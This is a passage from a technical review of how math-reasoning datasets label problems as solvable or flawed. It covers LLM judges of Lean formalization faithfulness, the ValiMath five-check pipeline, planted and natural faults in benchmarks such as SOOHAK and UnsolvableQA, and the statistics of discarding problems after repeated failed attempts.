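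Even a perfect score on this test would not establish that a model can judge solvability. Another of the audit's examples is a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The exercise is to find a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and has the same image under T as all of V. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", so the translation is unfaithful. But the result holds in every vector space, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it requires finite dimension. The axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses, guarantees that the null space has a complement, which can serve as U. The Lean statement is therefore provable, and a solvability filter should keep it.

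Of the six questions, the closest to solvability is whether the original problem is ambiguous, ill-posed or false, or whether the Lean version asserts an answer that contradicts the original solution. The models did badly on this question, and the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.29. GPT-5.2 scored 0.10 with reasoning and 0.00 without.

An example from the prompt suggests why the question is hard. It asks for quadratics f(x) = ax² + bx + c with a, b and c positive, where f takes the value 17 at two different primes p and q. If f(p) = f(q), then b = −a(p + q), which is negative, so no such quadratic exists. Comparing the Lean version with the original does not reveal this, so the judge has to do the algebra. The audit does not report how many of the 92 problems had this type of fault, so a few such problems may have determined the scores.

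### Newer judges of faithfulness

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 tested newer models. One was the test by Lin, Zhang and colleagues described earlier, which used 225 translations with two proved answers. GPT-6 Astra wrongly judged 17 of them faithful, and Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly judged 37 faithful. Gemini's 37 included all 17 of Astra's, so a second opinion from Gemini would not have caught any of Astra's errors. The set contains no translations known to be faithful, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

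In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts on individual statements with human annotations. On ProofNet, the model agreed with the annotators 90.5% of the time but passed 73.3% of the unfaithful statements. The published rates imply that only about 12% of the statements were unfaithful, which is why agreement was high. A judge that passed every statement would have agreed about 88% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 72.1% of the unfaithful items on ProofNet when it judged whole outputs.

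In *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested LeanScorer, which uses a language model (here GPT-5.6 Luna) to score parts of a translation and then combines the scores. LeanScorer rejected nearly all translations with ordinary faults, but it accepted 42% of 50 statements in which the researchers had made one small change of meaning. One change required a group to be commutative. This weakens the theorem, so it is still provable if the original was.

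The table treats "unfaithful" as the class to detect. For GPT-5.2, sensitivity and specificity refer to the audit's separate questions about types of fault.

| Judge | Test material | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 552 audit questions | 91% | about 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 225 translations with two proved answers | 92% | not measured |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | the same 225 translations | 84% | not measured |
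| GPT-5.4 mini | ProofNet | 27% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | miniF2F | 90% | 95% |
| LeanScorer with GPT-5.6 Luna | ProofNet translations with ordinary faults | 95% | 81% |
| LeanScorer with GPT-5.6 Luna | 50 statements with one small change | 58% | not measured |

A judge's error rate can vary widely with the source of the problems. GPT-5.4 mini flagged 90% of unfaithful statements from competition problems but only 27% of those from undergraduate textbooks. The prompt probably matters too. GPT-5.2's prompt had it look for one named type of fault at a time, which may have made it more likely to report one. A builder therefore needs to measure error rates with the actual prompt on a sample of the actual problems, rather than rely on those from a published benchmark.

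### What a proof settles about a translation

When a trusted Lean version of a problem exists, a prover can help check a new translation. An evaluation method called BEq+ tries to prove that each version implies the other. If it fails, the versions may still be equivalent, because the prover may have missed a proof. If it succeeds, the versions may still differ in meaning, since any two provable statements imply each other. Yu and colleagues point out that Lean can prove 1 + 1 = 2 equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, because both now have Lean proofs. BEq+ accepted 94 to 96% of 50 pairs of unrelated theorems. On ordinary translations, a stronger prover raised the number of wrong acceptances from 2 to 16 among 2,236 pairs.

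This weakness does not matter for solvability labels, because a proof that one statement implies another can settle the label without showing that the new version is faithful. If a trusted statement has a proof and implies the new version, the new version is provable. If the new version implies a statement that Lean has refuted, the new version is refutable.

Yu and colleagues propose a stricter method, which compares premises with premises and conclusions with conclusions. It returns "inconclusive" when the prover cannot settle a comparison. The method accepted none of the unrelated pairs and none of the 50 small changes, but it certified a difference in about 32% of the 787 pairs that reviewers had judged equivalent. Those certificates are valid under the method's strict definition of equivalence, which excludes many harmless reformulations.

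*Magenta* tested a system with and without a check that its formal translations were faithful. The system answers a problem in ordinary language, translates the problem and answer into Lean, and then tries to prove the result. On 30 competition problems from 2026, it obtained 19 proofs when a model judged the translations first, and all 19 answers were correct. Without the judge, it obtained 11 proofs, and 5 of the answers were wrong. Those five proofs were valid, but the theorems they proved did not match the original problems.

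The numbers are small, and the risk depends on the translator. When Lin, Zhang and colleagues used a stronger translator, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of mostly easier problems, only 0.7 to 1.2% of the answers that Lean accepted were wrong.

### Testing solvability labels directly

A direct test of solvability labels would take statements that have been proved or refuted in Lean and ask the judge about each one without showing it the proof. Li and colleagues' method can supply them, because each counterexample their models find refutes a statement that differs from a proved theorem by one missing premise. The models solved 54% of 3,000 held-out tasks within nine attempts, which would give about 1,600 such pairs. The judge's verdicts on the refuted statements would measure its sensitivity, and those on the theorems would measure its specificity. Since the two statements in a pair look almost the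 same, the judge could not do well by reacting to unusual wording or apparent difficulty.

Such a test would probably overstate the judge's accuracy on a dataset like D_3k, because it would include only statements that small provers could settle, which are likely to be easier to judge. But GPT-5 mini labeled theorems that earlier provers had mostly failed to prove or refute. To check those labels, a builder would have to run much stronger provers on a random sample of both the kept and the removed theorems, and pass any that remain unsettled to experts.

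## Checking labels on problems in ordinary language against expert judgement

Lean cannot check a verdict on a problem written in ordinary language, so researchers need another way to establish which problems are flawed. They can have mathematically trained people annotate each problem, or take a sound problem and break it on purpose, for example by deleting a number the solver needs. Both methods produce some wrong labels, because annotators overlook faults and an altered problem may still have a single answer.

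### ValiMath and its five checks

*Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents ValiMath, a set of 2,147 machine-generated questions. Experts judged 1,299 of them sound and 848 flawed, and for each flawed question they recorded which of five checks it failed first. An older set, MathClean (February 2025), has mostly simpler questions and lacks this detail.

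MathQ-Verify is a pipeline in which a model applies the same five checks to a question in stages. One of the paper's examples asks for the perimeter of a square plot whose area is −325 square metres. The list illustrates each check with that question or a variation of it, and gives the number of ValiMath questions for which that check is the first they fail.

1. Instructions (143 questions). The model looks for text that does not belong in a mathematics question, such as "please rewrite", and for an answer included by mistake. The plot question passes.
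2. Language (119). A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, looks for errors in spelling, grammar and formatting. The question passes again. The pipeline separates its conditions (the plot is square, the area is −325) from its goal (the perimeter).
3. Single conditions (171). An area cannot be negative, so the question fails. If the area is corrected to 325, it passes.
4. Contradictions (300). The corrected question passes. It would fail if it also gave the side as 20 metres, because the area would then be 400.
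5. Missing information (115). The side is √325, or about 18.03 metres, which gives a perimeter of about 72.1 metres, so the corrected question passes. It would fail if the plot were only rectangular, since a plot of 13 by 25 metres has a perimeter of 76 and one of 5 by 65 has a perimeter of 140.

The contradiction check must come before the check for missing information. Anything follows from contradictory conditions, so a contradictory question would otherwise count as complete. The last check is the hardest, since it often amounts to solving the problem.

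"Flawed" is a broader category than "unsolvable". The 262 questions that fail one of the first two checks may still have a definite answer. For example, "Find x if 2x + 5 = 11. The answer is x = 3" is a poor test question because it includes its own answer, but it is solvable. A judge that flagged every ill-posed question and nothing else might therefore flag only 586 of the 848 flawed questions, or 69%.

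### What the published scores measure

Shen and colleagues treat sound questions as the positive class. Their recall is therefore the share of sound questions that are accepted, which would be called specificity if flawed questions were the positive class. Their precision is the share of accepted questions that are sound.

DeepSeek-R1's scores depend on which class is treated as the one to detect. With the five checks, it accepted 895 of the 1,299 sound questions and 137 of the 848 flawed ones. The published figures, 87% precision and 69% recall, treat "sound" as the class to detect. With "flawed" as that class, sensitivity is 84% and specificity is 69%, but precision is only 64%, because 404 of the 1,115 questions the judge flagged were sound.

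F1, the paper's main summary score, also depends on this choice. On ValiMath, accepting every question would give an F1 of 75.4%. When asked directly whether each question was correct, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o scored below that, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5%.

The paper's abstract reports that the five checks raise F1 by up to 25 percentage points over a single direct question. The introduction reports a gain of nearly 15% on ValiMath, but the largest gain in the ValiMath results is about 6 points. The 25 points come from Llama-3.1-8B on the easier half of MathClean, where F1 rose from 47% to 73% while accuracy rose only from 60% to 66%. If F1 is defined the same way there, correct acceptances rose from 18% to 45% of all questions and correct rejections fell from 42% to 20%, which means the model went from rejecting too many questions to accepting too many.

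The accuracy, precision and F1 scores are enough to reconstruct sensitivity and specificity for each judge on ValiMath:

| Judge | Sensitivity, direct question | Sensitivity, five checks | Specificity, direct question | Specificity, five checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39% | 36% | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 62% | 70% | 79% |
| o4-mini | 69% | 69% | 76% | 86% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56% | 76% | 78% | 80% |
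| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 80% | 73% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 84% | 69% | 69% |

The five checks helped all of these judges except perhaps Qwen2.5-72B, but in different ways. o4-mini accepted 125 more sound questions and caught almost exactly as many flawed ones as before. DeepSeek-R1 caught 115 more flawed questions and accepted one more sound one. Qwen2.5-72B became more lenient and caught fewer flawed questions, although its F1 went up. Splitting a question into stages therefore doesn't always make a judge stricter.

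Models trained specifically for mathematics were not good judges, partly because they did not follow the required format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave no readable verdict on 377 of the 2,147 questions when asked directly, and on 615 with the five checks.

### Which checks do the work

Shen and colleagues also removed one check at a time, with o4-mini as the judge. Their precision and F1 scores imply these counts:

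| Check removed | Flawed questions flagged (of 848) | Sound questions flagged (of 1,299) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 584 | 182 |
| Instructions | 542 | 188 |
| Language | 464 | 177 |
| Single conditions | 573 | 186 |
| Contradictions | 543 | 158 |
| Missing information | 551 | 145 |

Removing the language check has the largest effect. The pipeline then flags 120 fewer flawed questions, close to the 119 that the annotators rejected for their language. Language faults matter least for solvability. The other four checks together flag 464 flawed questions, while o4-mini flagged 582 when asked a single direct question, but the four checks raise far fewer false alarms (177 against 307).

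Removing the contradiction check loses only 41 correct flags, even though 300 questions have a contradiction as their first fault. Either the other checks also reject most of the contradictory questions or the contradiction check misses many of them, but we can't tell which from the published scores. The check for missing information adds 33 correct flags and 37 false alarms, so o4-mini was wrong slightly more often than right when this check alone decided the outcome. A model that fails to find a solution can mistake the question for an incomplete one.

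Shen and colleagues compared the questions the pipeline accepted with all those the annotators judged sound, and found a similar mix of topics and difficulty levels. GPT-4o had assigned the topic and difficulty labels. If those labels are roughly right, the filter did not mainly remove hard questions, at least within ValiMath's range.

### Voting

Shen and colleagues then had several models run the five checks, and accepted a question if enough of them accepted it. Some of the results, converted to the same terms, are:

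| Rule for accepting a question | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flawed share of accepted questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 accepts | 84% | 69% | 13% |
| At least one of two models accepts | 75% | 79% | 17% |
| Both models accept | 89% | 63% | 10% |
| At least two of three models accept | 81% | 76% | 14% |
| All five models accept | 94% | 51% | 8% |

The paper recommends requiring two models to agree, which gives its headline "90% precision and 63% recall". This rule keeps 815 sound questions and 95 flawed ones, and discards 484 sound ones. It may be acceptable for a builder who can easily generate more questions, but it would be a poor rule for scarce problems written by experts.

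A two-out-of-three majority vote was correct on 78.1% of the questions, compared with 79.2% for o4-mini alone, so voting mainly changed the balance between the two kinds of error.

The counts also suggest that this is because the two models often accept the same flawed questions. The second model in the two-model rules must be Gemini 2.5 Pro, because only its scores fit. Gemini accepted 166 flawed questions and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 137. If their mistakes were independent, about 27 flawed questions would have been accepted by both models, but the actual number was 95.

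Both models also rejected 270 questions that the annotators had judged sound, whereas independent errors would have produced about 109 such cases. Some may be sound questions that any model would reject. Others may be flawed questions that the annotators missed, in which case both models were right and ValiMath's labels are wrong. Having new experts examine those 270 would be an easy way to estimate how reliable the labels are.

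### How the questions were selected

ValiMath began as 10,000 questions synthesized from NuminaMath, which also supplied most of the original problems behind D_3k. Shen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to pre-screen the questions, aiming for a pool of about 4,000, 25% of them sound. But the experts judged 60.5% of the final 2,147 questions sound.

This result looks very bad for Qwen2.5-72B. Suppose the final set was a random sample of a pool with exactly the intended mix, so that the model had labelled 25% of the questions sound. Even if all of those labels were right, it would have labelled another 35.5% of the questions flawed when they were sound. Almost half of its "flawed" labels (35.5 out of 75) would then be wrong.

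That conclusion depends on how the team cut about 4,000 questions to 2,147, which the paper does not explain. If the team dropped only questions that Qwen2.5-72B had correctly labelled flawed, perhaps to balance the set, as few as 10% of the model's 3,000 "flawed" labels would be wrong.

The model's later scores are also hard to reconcile with the pre-screening. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-72B labelled 1,689 of the final questions sound. A pool of 4,000 with the intended mix would contain only 1,000 questions that it had labelled sound during pre-screening, so at least 689 labels would have had to change from unsound to sound. More likely, the pre-screening used a different prompt or never reached the intended mix. The 60.5% therefore shows that the pre-screening did not deliver what the team wanted, but it is not the model's error rate. The model's sensitivity is also unknown, because measuring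 it would require expert labels for the questions the pre-screening left out.

If the pre-screening favored questions that looked suspicious to a model, ValiMath contains an unusually large share of sound questions that look flawed. The other judges would then also raise more false alarms on ValiMath than on the original 10,000, and the tables above would understate their specificity in ordinary use.

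### Problems broken on purpose

*ReliableMath* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) creates flawed problems rather than searching for them. It starts with 313 sound problems, from high-school exercises to olympiad questions, and adds 1,102 broken versions in which essential information is missing or contradicted. People checked the results. Accuracy on the whole set means little, because a judge could score 78% by calling every problem broken. Each original has three or four broken versions on average, so a judge that misunderstands one original can make the same mistake several times.

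Human checking is necessary because deleting or changing a condition has unpredictable effects. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem in which a polynomial f satisfies f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x and f(f(x)) = 25x + 30, and the task is to find f(1). The first equation alone forces f(x) = 5x + 5, so the answer is 10, and deleting the second equation leaves the problem solvable. Changing the 30 to 31 makes the problem contradictory, but a solver who uses only the first equation will still answer 10 without noticing the contradiction.

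The task given to the model also affects the results. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested models on ReliableMath and translations of it. Most models rarely called a broken problem unsolvable when they were simply told to solve it, but all of them did so much more often when the prompt mentioned that possibility. Ma, Dai and colleagues report similar behavior on their own benchmark, Unreasonable Math Problems, where models often treated flawed problems as sound. A model's failure to object while solving a problem is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform as a judge.

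UnsolvableQA, the set that Peng and colleagues built for their study of solvability, has two parts. Its puzzles have labels that a program can confirm by search. For the mathematical part, they started from problems in the AIME, an American high-school competition, and proceeded as follows:

1. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved the original, to confirm that the problem was within a strong model's reach.
2. The same model planned a contradiction. It either added a conflicting condition or altered a step of the solution so that it broke a basic rule of mathematics.
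3. A model wrote a new problem around the plan, in the style of the original.
4. DeepSeek-R1 looked for a contradiction in the new problem without help.
5. If it found none, Peng and colleagues showed it the planned contradiction and asked again.

They kept a problem if either of the last two steps confirmed it was unsolvable, and then checked the test problems by hand. The test set has 47 broken problems and the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The training set has 32 broken problems and 50 sound ones, and a later section describes its effects.

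The hand-checking matters because showing DeepSeek-R1 the plan makes the last question a leading one. The plan describes a contradiction, but the rewritten text might not contain it, for example because the wording allows another reading. A model that has just read the plan may agree anyway, much as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash readily reversed their "faithful" verdicts after a leading question.

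Without the last step, the set would contain only faults that DeepSeek-R1 had found by itself, so DeepSeek-R1 and similar models would score misleadingly well on it. Showing the plan lets harder faults into the set.

### Planted and natural faults

A planted fault is probably easier to find than a natural one, because the person or model that plants it can describe it, while an author who makes a mistake has overlooked it. The added condition may also look out of place. One AIME problem defines N as the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, and asks for the sum of the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1,000. The broken version adds the condition that N and this sum leave the same remainder when divided by 7. Competition problems rarely include a condition with no purpose, so a model could flag the problem as suspect before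 doing any mathematics.

Using models to check the problems adds to this bias, because a problem stays in the set only if a model can identify its fault, with or without help. The original problems are also public, so a model that has memorized one can detect a missing number or an added sentence.

In this example, however, the model still has to solve the problem to confirm the fault. N is 5,694, and the sum is 5 + 694 = 699. Dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 3 for 5,694 and 6 for 699, so the extra condition fails. It also fails for 5,624, the only other number with the digit property. Familiarity with the original problem can help a model notice a planted fault, but it can also lead the model to miss the fault and just give the remembered answer, 699.

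The results confirm that planted faults are not always easy. Peng and colleagues had models solve the problems and allowed them to answer "unsolvable". On the 107 AIME problems, the results were:

| Model | Sound problems solved | Broken problems called unsolvable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-R | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 62% | 43% |

Gemini 3 Pro solved the most sound problems and caught the fewest broken ones. It was willing to answer "unsolvable", since it recognized at least 90% of the unsolvable instances of every type of puzzle. But the puzzles require only deciding whether a solution exists, while in a broken AIME problem a model can often find a plausible answer without using the condition that conflicts with it.

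### Flawed submissions by mathematicians

SOOHAK includes difficult mathematics problems with naturally occurring faults. Son and colleagues collected new problems from mathematicians and students for a South Korean government competition between AI developers. Two reviewers checked the submissions and rejected some because they were contradictory, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. In May 2026 the team published results on 99 of the rejected problems, which they call refusal questions.

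A model gets credit only if it explains that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. Declining to answer without engaging with the mathematics counts as a failure. The published scores cover eleven models released up to early 2026, each with three attempts per problem. The last column gives the average score on SOOHAK's 340 hardest sound problems, for comparison:

| Model | Faults found, average attempt | Faults found in at least one of three attempts | Hard sound problems solved, average attempt |
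|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5 | 49% | 74% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44% | 61% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 51% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 51% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41% | 56% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 35% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 33% | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 3% | 5% | 8% |

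The percentages for faults measure only sensitivity, because all 99 refusal questions are flawed. GLM-5 leads on the flawed problems and solves few of the hard sound ones, which might mean it is more careful or just objects more often. Counting how often each model objected to the 340 sound problems would distinguish the two explanations.

Repeated attempts help less than the averages suggest. If GPT-5 had a 43% chance of finding each fault on each attempt, three attempts would find about 82% of them. It found only 62% in at least one of three attempts, so it must find some faults almost every time and others almost never.

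More computation didn't clearly help either. When Son and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B from medium to high effort, the share of hard sound problems it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 19% to 26%, but the share of faults it found fell from 61% to 53%. With 99 problems, the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that extra effort helped the model find faults the way it helped it solve sound problems.

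The reviewers identified many suspect problems by comparing the problem authors' answers with several models' answers. A fault that misled the author and the models in the same way would have been harder to notice, so the faults in the 99 problems may be easier to detect than natural faults in general. Some faults probably also remain in the accepted problems. An outside organization questioned about 5% of a random sample, and Son and colleagues treat that as an upper limit on the rate of serious errors. At that rate, up to 17 of the 340 hard problems would be flawed.

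### Where the results agree and conflict

On all three sets, skill at solving problems poorly predicts skill at finding flaws. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the sound problems in both UnsolvableQA's AIME set and SOOHAK's hard set, but not on the flawed problems in either. On ValiMath, the judges that caught the largest share of flawed questions also rejected about 30% of the sound ones. High sensitivity on a set containing only flawed problems is therefore weak evidence that a judge would make a good filter.

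The share of faults that a model finds differs widely between the sets. When asked directly to judge the questions, Qwen3-235B flagged 56% of the flawed ones in ValiMath. A later "thinking" version found only 3% of the faults in SOOHAK. The SOOHAK problems are much harder, none of them is flawed merely in its spelling or instructions, and the model was trying to solve them rather than judge them. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

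The comparison between planted and natural faults is also unclear. Gemini 3 Pro caught 21% of the planted faults in the AIME problems and 41% of the natural ones in SOOHAK, the opposite of what we would expect if planted faults were easier to catch. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the two rates were almost equal, at 43%. But the prompts and the mathematics differed, and UnsolvableQA has only 47 broken problems. A fair comparison would use the same judge and prompt for both kinds of fault, in problems of similar difficulty. It would also include sound problems to measure false alarms.

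## Using failed attempts as evidence that a problem is unsolvable

Many dataset builders have a model attempt each problem k times and discard the problem if no final answer matches the answer key. They never ask the model whether the problem is solvable. For formal statements, Lean checks each attempted proof, so no key is needed. The filters for D_3k also used pass rates, but only to remove theorems that were too easy.

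The main reason for this rule is to save compute. Common training methods score each attempt relative to the others at the same problem, so the solver learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. That justifies leaving the problem out of one training run. But some builders also call such problems "unsolvable", which is a claim about the problem itself and needs separate evidence.

### How often the rule discards sound problems

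Suppose a model solves a sound problem in a share p of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail, and that the builder wrongly removes the problem, is

(1 − p)^k

If a model solves a sound problem on 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails every time is 0.95⁸, or 66%, for eight attempts and 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, for sixteen. The model should always fail on an unsolvable problem, so sixteen failures are weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable, because they are only about 2.3 times as likely for an unsolvable problem as for a sound one with a 5% pass rate.

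| Pass rate p | 5 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 17% | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 77% | 66% | 44% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 92% | 85% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 36% |

Extra attempts help little when the pass rate p is near zero. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then roughly k × p, so at a pass rate of 0.1%, going from 8 attempts to 16 raises it from 0.8% to 1.6%. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts, which is 59 at a pass rate of 5% and nearly 3,000 at 0.1%. However many attempts fail, p could still be very small rather than zero.

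The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using a collection's average pass rate in it underestimates the share of sound problems that would be discarded. If a model solves half of the sound problems 10% of the time each and never solves the other half, its average pass rate is 5%. Discarding every problem it fails sixteen times in a row would then remove 59% of the sound problems, while the formula gives 44%.

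Labels based on a few attempts can also change when the same model tries again. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. In 448 cases across 19 pairs of models, the trained model solved a problem that the base model had missed in all eight answers. When the researchers sampled again, the base models solved the problem in 244 of these cases (54%). A trained model had already solved each of these problems, so the share would probably be lower among all problems that a base model missed eight times.

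The opposite bias affects problems that a builder selects because of a success. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems that two models failed in all 16 attempts, while a third setup solved each at least once. The third setup's pass rate on these problems was 9.4% at first, but fell to 3.6% with 256 samples. At 3.6%, the chance of failing 16 times in a row is 56%, so the same setup could easily have missed half the problems on another run.

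### Wrong keys and faulty graders

The measured pass rate is the share of attempts that match the answer key, so a wrong key can reduce it to zero however good the model is. For example, the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 7 is 2, since 1,024 = 7 × 146 + 2. If the key lists 4, a model that solves the problem every time scores 0 out of 16, and the rule discards a sound problem. A model that guesses at random between 0 and 6 has about a 92% chance of matching the key at least once in 16 attempts, so the rule would probably keep the problem if that model were used.

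The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) drops questions on which a strong model does worse than a weak one, because their answer keys are more likely to be wrong. Difficulty alone should not produce this pattern, but small samples can produce it by chance. If two models each solve a problem half the time and each makes eight attempts, the first will do worse than the second in 40% of cases, so the rule needs many attempts or a wide margin.

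A faulty grader can also make a solvable problem look unsolvable, even when the answer key is right. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ways in which automatic graders reject correct answers. For example, a grader may reject "5, 3, 4" because the key has "3, 4, 5", or read only one of two valid answers. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one grader lost the exponent when it read a². Such errors can recur on every attempt, so more attempts do not help. A length limit can also cause every attempt to fail. He, Liu and colleagues cut off each attempt at about 32,000 tokens, so every attempt at a problem that needs a longer solution will fail.

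A successful attempt does not prove that a problem is sound, either. After removing the problems that their models never solved, He and colleagues had people inspect a few hundred of the rest. One problem read "Five spherical surfaces can divide space int parts." Five spheres can divide space into as many as 30 parts, or as few as six if none of them touch, and the problem doesn't specify which number is required. In another, the solver had to choose which "of the following numbers" equals 33 million, but the problem listed no numbers. A model had still matched the answer key at least once in 16 attempts on each problem. He and colleagues suggest that it had trained on similar problems or that the answers were easy to guess.

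After the attempts, they therefore had two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, each vote 16 times on whether a problem was clear, complete and well formatted. They kept a problem if at least 9 of the 32 votes were favorable, which removed between 1,000 and 2,000 problems. Because the threshold was low, some incomplete problems probably remained.

### Five pipelines from 2025

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest support for discarding unsolved problems. DeepSeek-R1 made up to eight attempts at each question, and people who inspected the questions it consistently failed often found ambiguity or errors from scanning the original text. Much of the material came from online sources that software had scanned and parsed, so flawed questions were probably common. In a cleaner collection, a larger share of the unsolved questions would just be hard. The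 paper also doesn't give a rate for these flaws, so someone building a dataset can't work out how many sound questions were lost.

Chen and colleagues kept a question only if the majority answer matched the answer key, a much stricter rule than requiring one success. If "majority" means at least five of eight attempts, a sound question with a 30% pass rate has only a 6% chance of being kept, compared with 94% under the one-success rule. If it means the most common answer, more of these questions would be kept, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

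In *Magistral*, Mistral AI (2025) graded its problems twice. Mistral Large 2 first attempted each problem 16 times, and the team set aside those it never solved or solved too easily. They trained a stronger model with 24 billion parameters on the rest, and that model then attempted every problem in the original pool 16 times. The team explains that Mistral Large 2 alone would probably have discarded many hard but sound problems as unsolvable.

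The second pass can make a large difference. If Mistral Large 2 solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16. If the stronger model solves the same problem in 20% of its attempts, its chance is 97%. The published counts do not show how many problems the stronger model solved that Mistral Large 2 had not.

Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2025), in *MiMo*, used different models to filter out the hardest and easiest problems. They first removed problems that "advanced reasoning models" could not solve, and described these as either too difficult or having incorrect answer keys. A version of MiMo-7B, the model they were training, then attempted each remaining problem 16 times. They removed only the problems it solved more than 90% of the time, so a problem could stay in even if MiMo-7B never solved it.

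In *MiroMind-M1*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had one model attempt each problem five times, and removed as "unsolvable" the problems it never solved. For problems from the Skywork collection, they used the collection's existing record of 16 attempts by the same model. Their dataset therefore combines two standards. A sound problem with a 5% pass rate had a 77% chance of being removed after five attempts and a 44% chance after 16.

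| Model in training | Model making the attempts | Attempts | Problems dropped as too hard or faulty | Math problems |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| AceReason-Nemotron | DeepSeek-R1 | up to 8 | majority answer does not match the key | about 49,000 kept |
| Magistral | Mistral Large 2, then a stronger 24B model | 16 each | never solved, or majority contradicts the key | 501,000 cut to 38,000 |
| MiMo-7B | advanced reasoning models | not stated | never solved | 100,000 kept |
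| Skywork-OR1-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | never solved | 105,000 cut to about 48,500 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16 | never solved | 105,000 cut to about 39,200 |
| MiroMind-M1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5 or 16 | never solved | about 1 million cut to 62,118 |

The last column also reflects the removal of easy problems and, in some pipelines, of duplicates and unsuitable formats, so it does not show how many problems each team considered unsolvable. The Skywork figures are from before the judges voted.

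He and colleagues report that their smaller model failed every attempt on 21.4% of the 105,000 math problems, and that their larger model, more than four times the size, failed every attempt on 20.7%. The larger model was still clearly the better solver, since it solved 42.0% of the problems on every attempt, compared with 32.4% for the smaller one. On programming problems, the share never solved fell much further, from 28% for the smaller model to 17.1% for the larger.

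The difference may come from the answer keys. He and colleagues ran the original solutions to the programming problems and kept only problems whose solutions passed every test. For the math problems, they only checked that the key matched the answer in the accompanying solution, which could be wrong. If many of the 21,700 math problems that the larger model never solved have wrong keys or missing information, a better solver would not help. However, both models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and may share its weaknesses. The totals also don't show whether the two models failed on the same problems.

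### When most attempts agree with each other but not with the key

Counting failures ignores what the wrong answers were. If 16 attempts give 16 different answers, the problem may be too hard for the model. If 14 of them give the same answer and the answer key gives a different one, the key may be wrong. Answers that fall into two or more groups may point to an ambiguous problem, such as one about a backpack with two prices and two discounts.

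After filtering by pass rate, *Magistral* also filtered by agreement, discarding a math problem if a majority of the stronger model's answers agreed with each other but not with the key. For programming problems, the keys are tests. If no solution passed a test but enough of them gave the same result, the team assumed that the test was wrong and replaced its expected result with the most common one. This saves a sound problem if that result is right, but introduces a wrong key if it is not.

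Agreement among failed attempts is good evidence that a problem or its answer key is wrong when the model usually solves problems of that kind and its mistakes vary. For instance, if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same wrong answer. Agreement is poor evidence when a tempting shortcut gives a wrong answer. One, two, three and four spheres can divide space into at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts. A model that continues the pattern will answer 32 for five spheres, but the right answer is 30. If most attempts do this, the filter will discard a sound problem with a correct key.

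An example with invented numbers shows how much difficulty matters. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys:

| | Problems the model finds easy | Problems the model finds hard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong keys that a majority contradicts | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct keys that a majority contradicts | 19 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of contradicted keys that are wrong | 68% | 14% |

On the hard problems, most of the contradicted answer keys are correct, so the filter removes 95 sound problems to catch 15 wrong keys. Those 95 may be the problems the builder most wants to keep, because the model makes a consistent mistake on them that it needs to unlearn.

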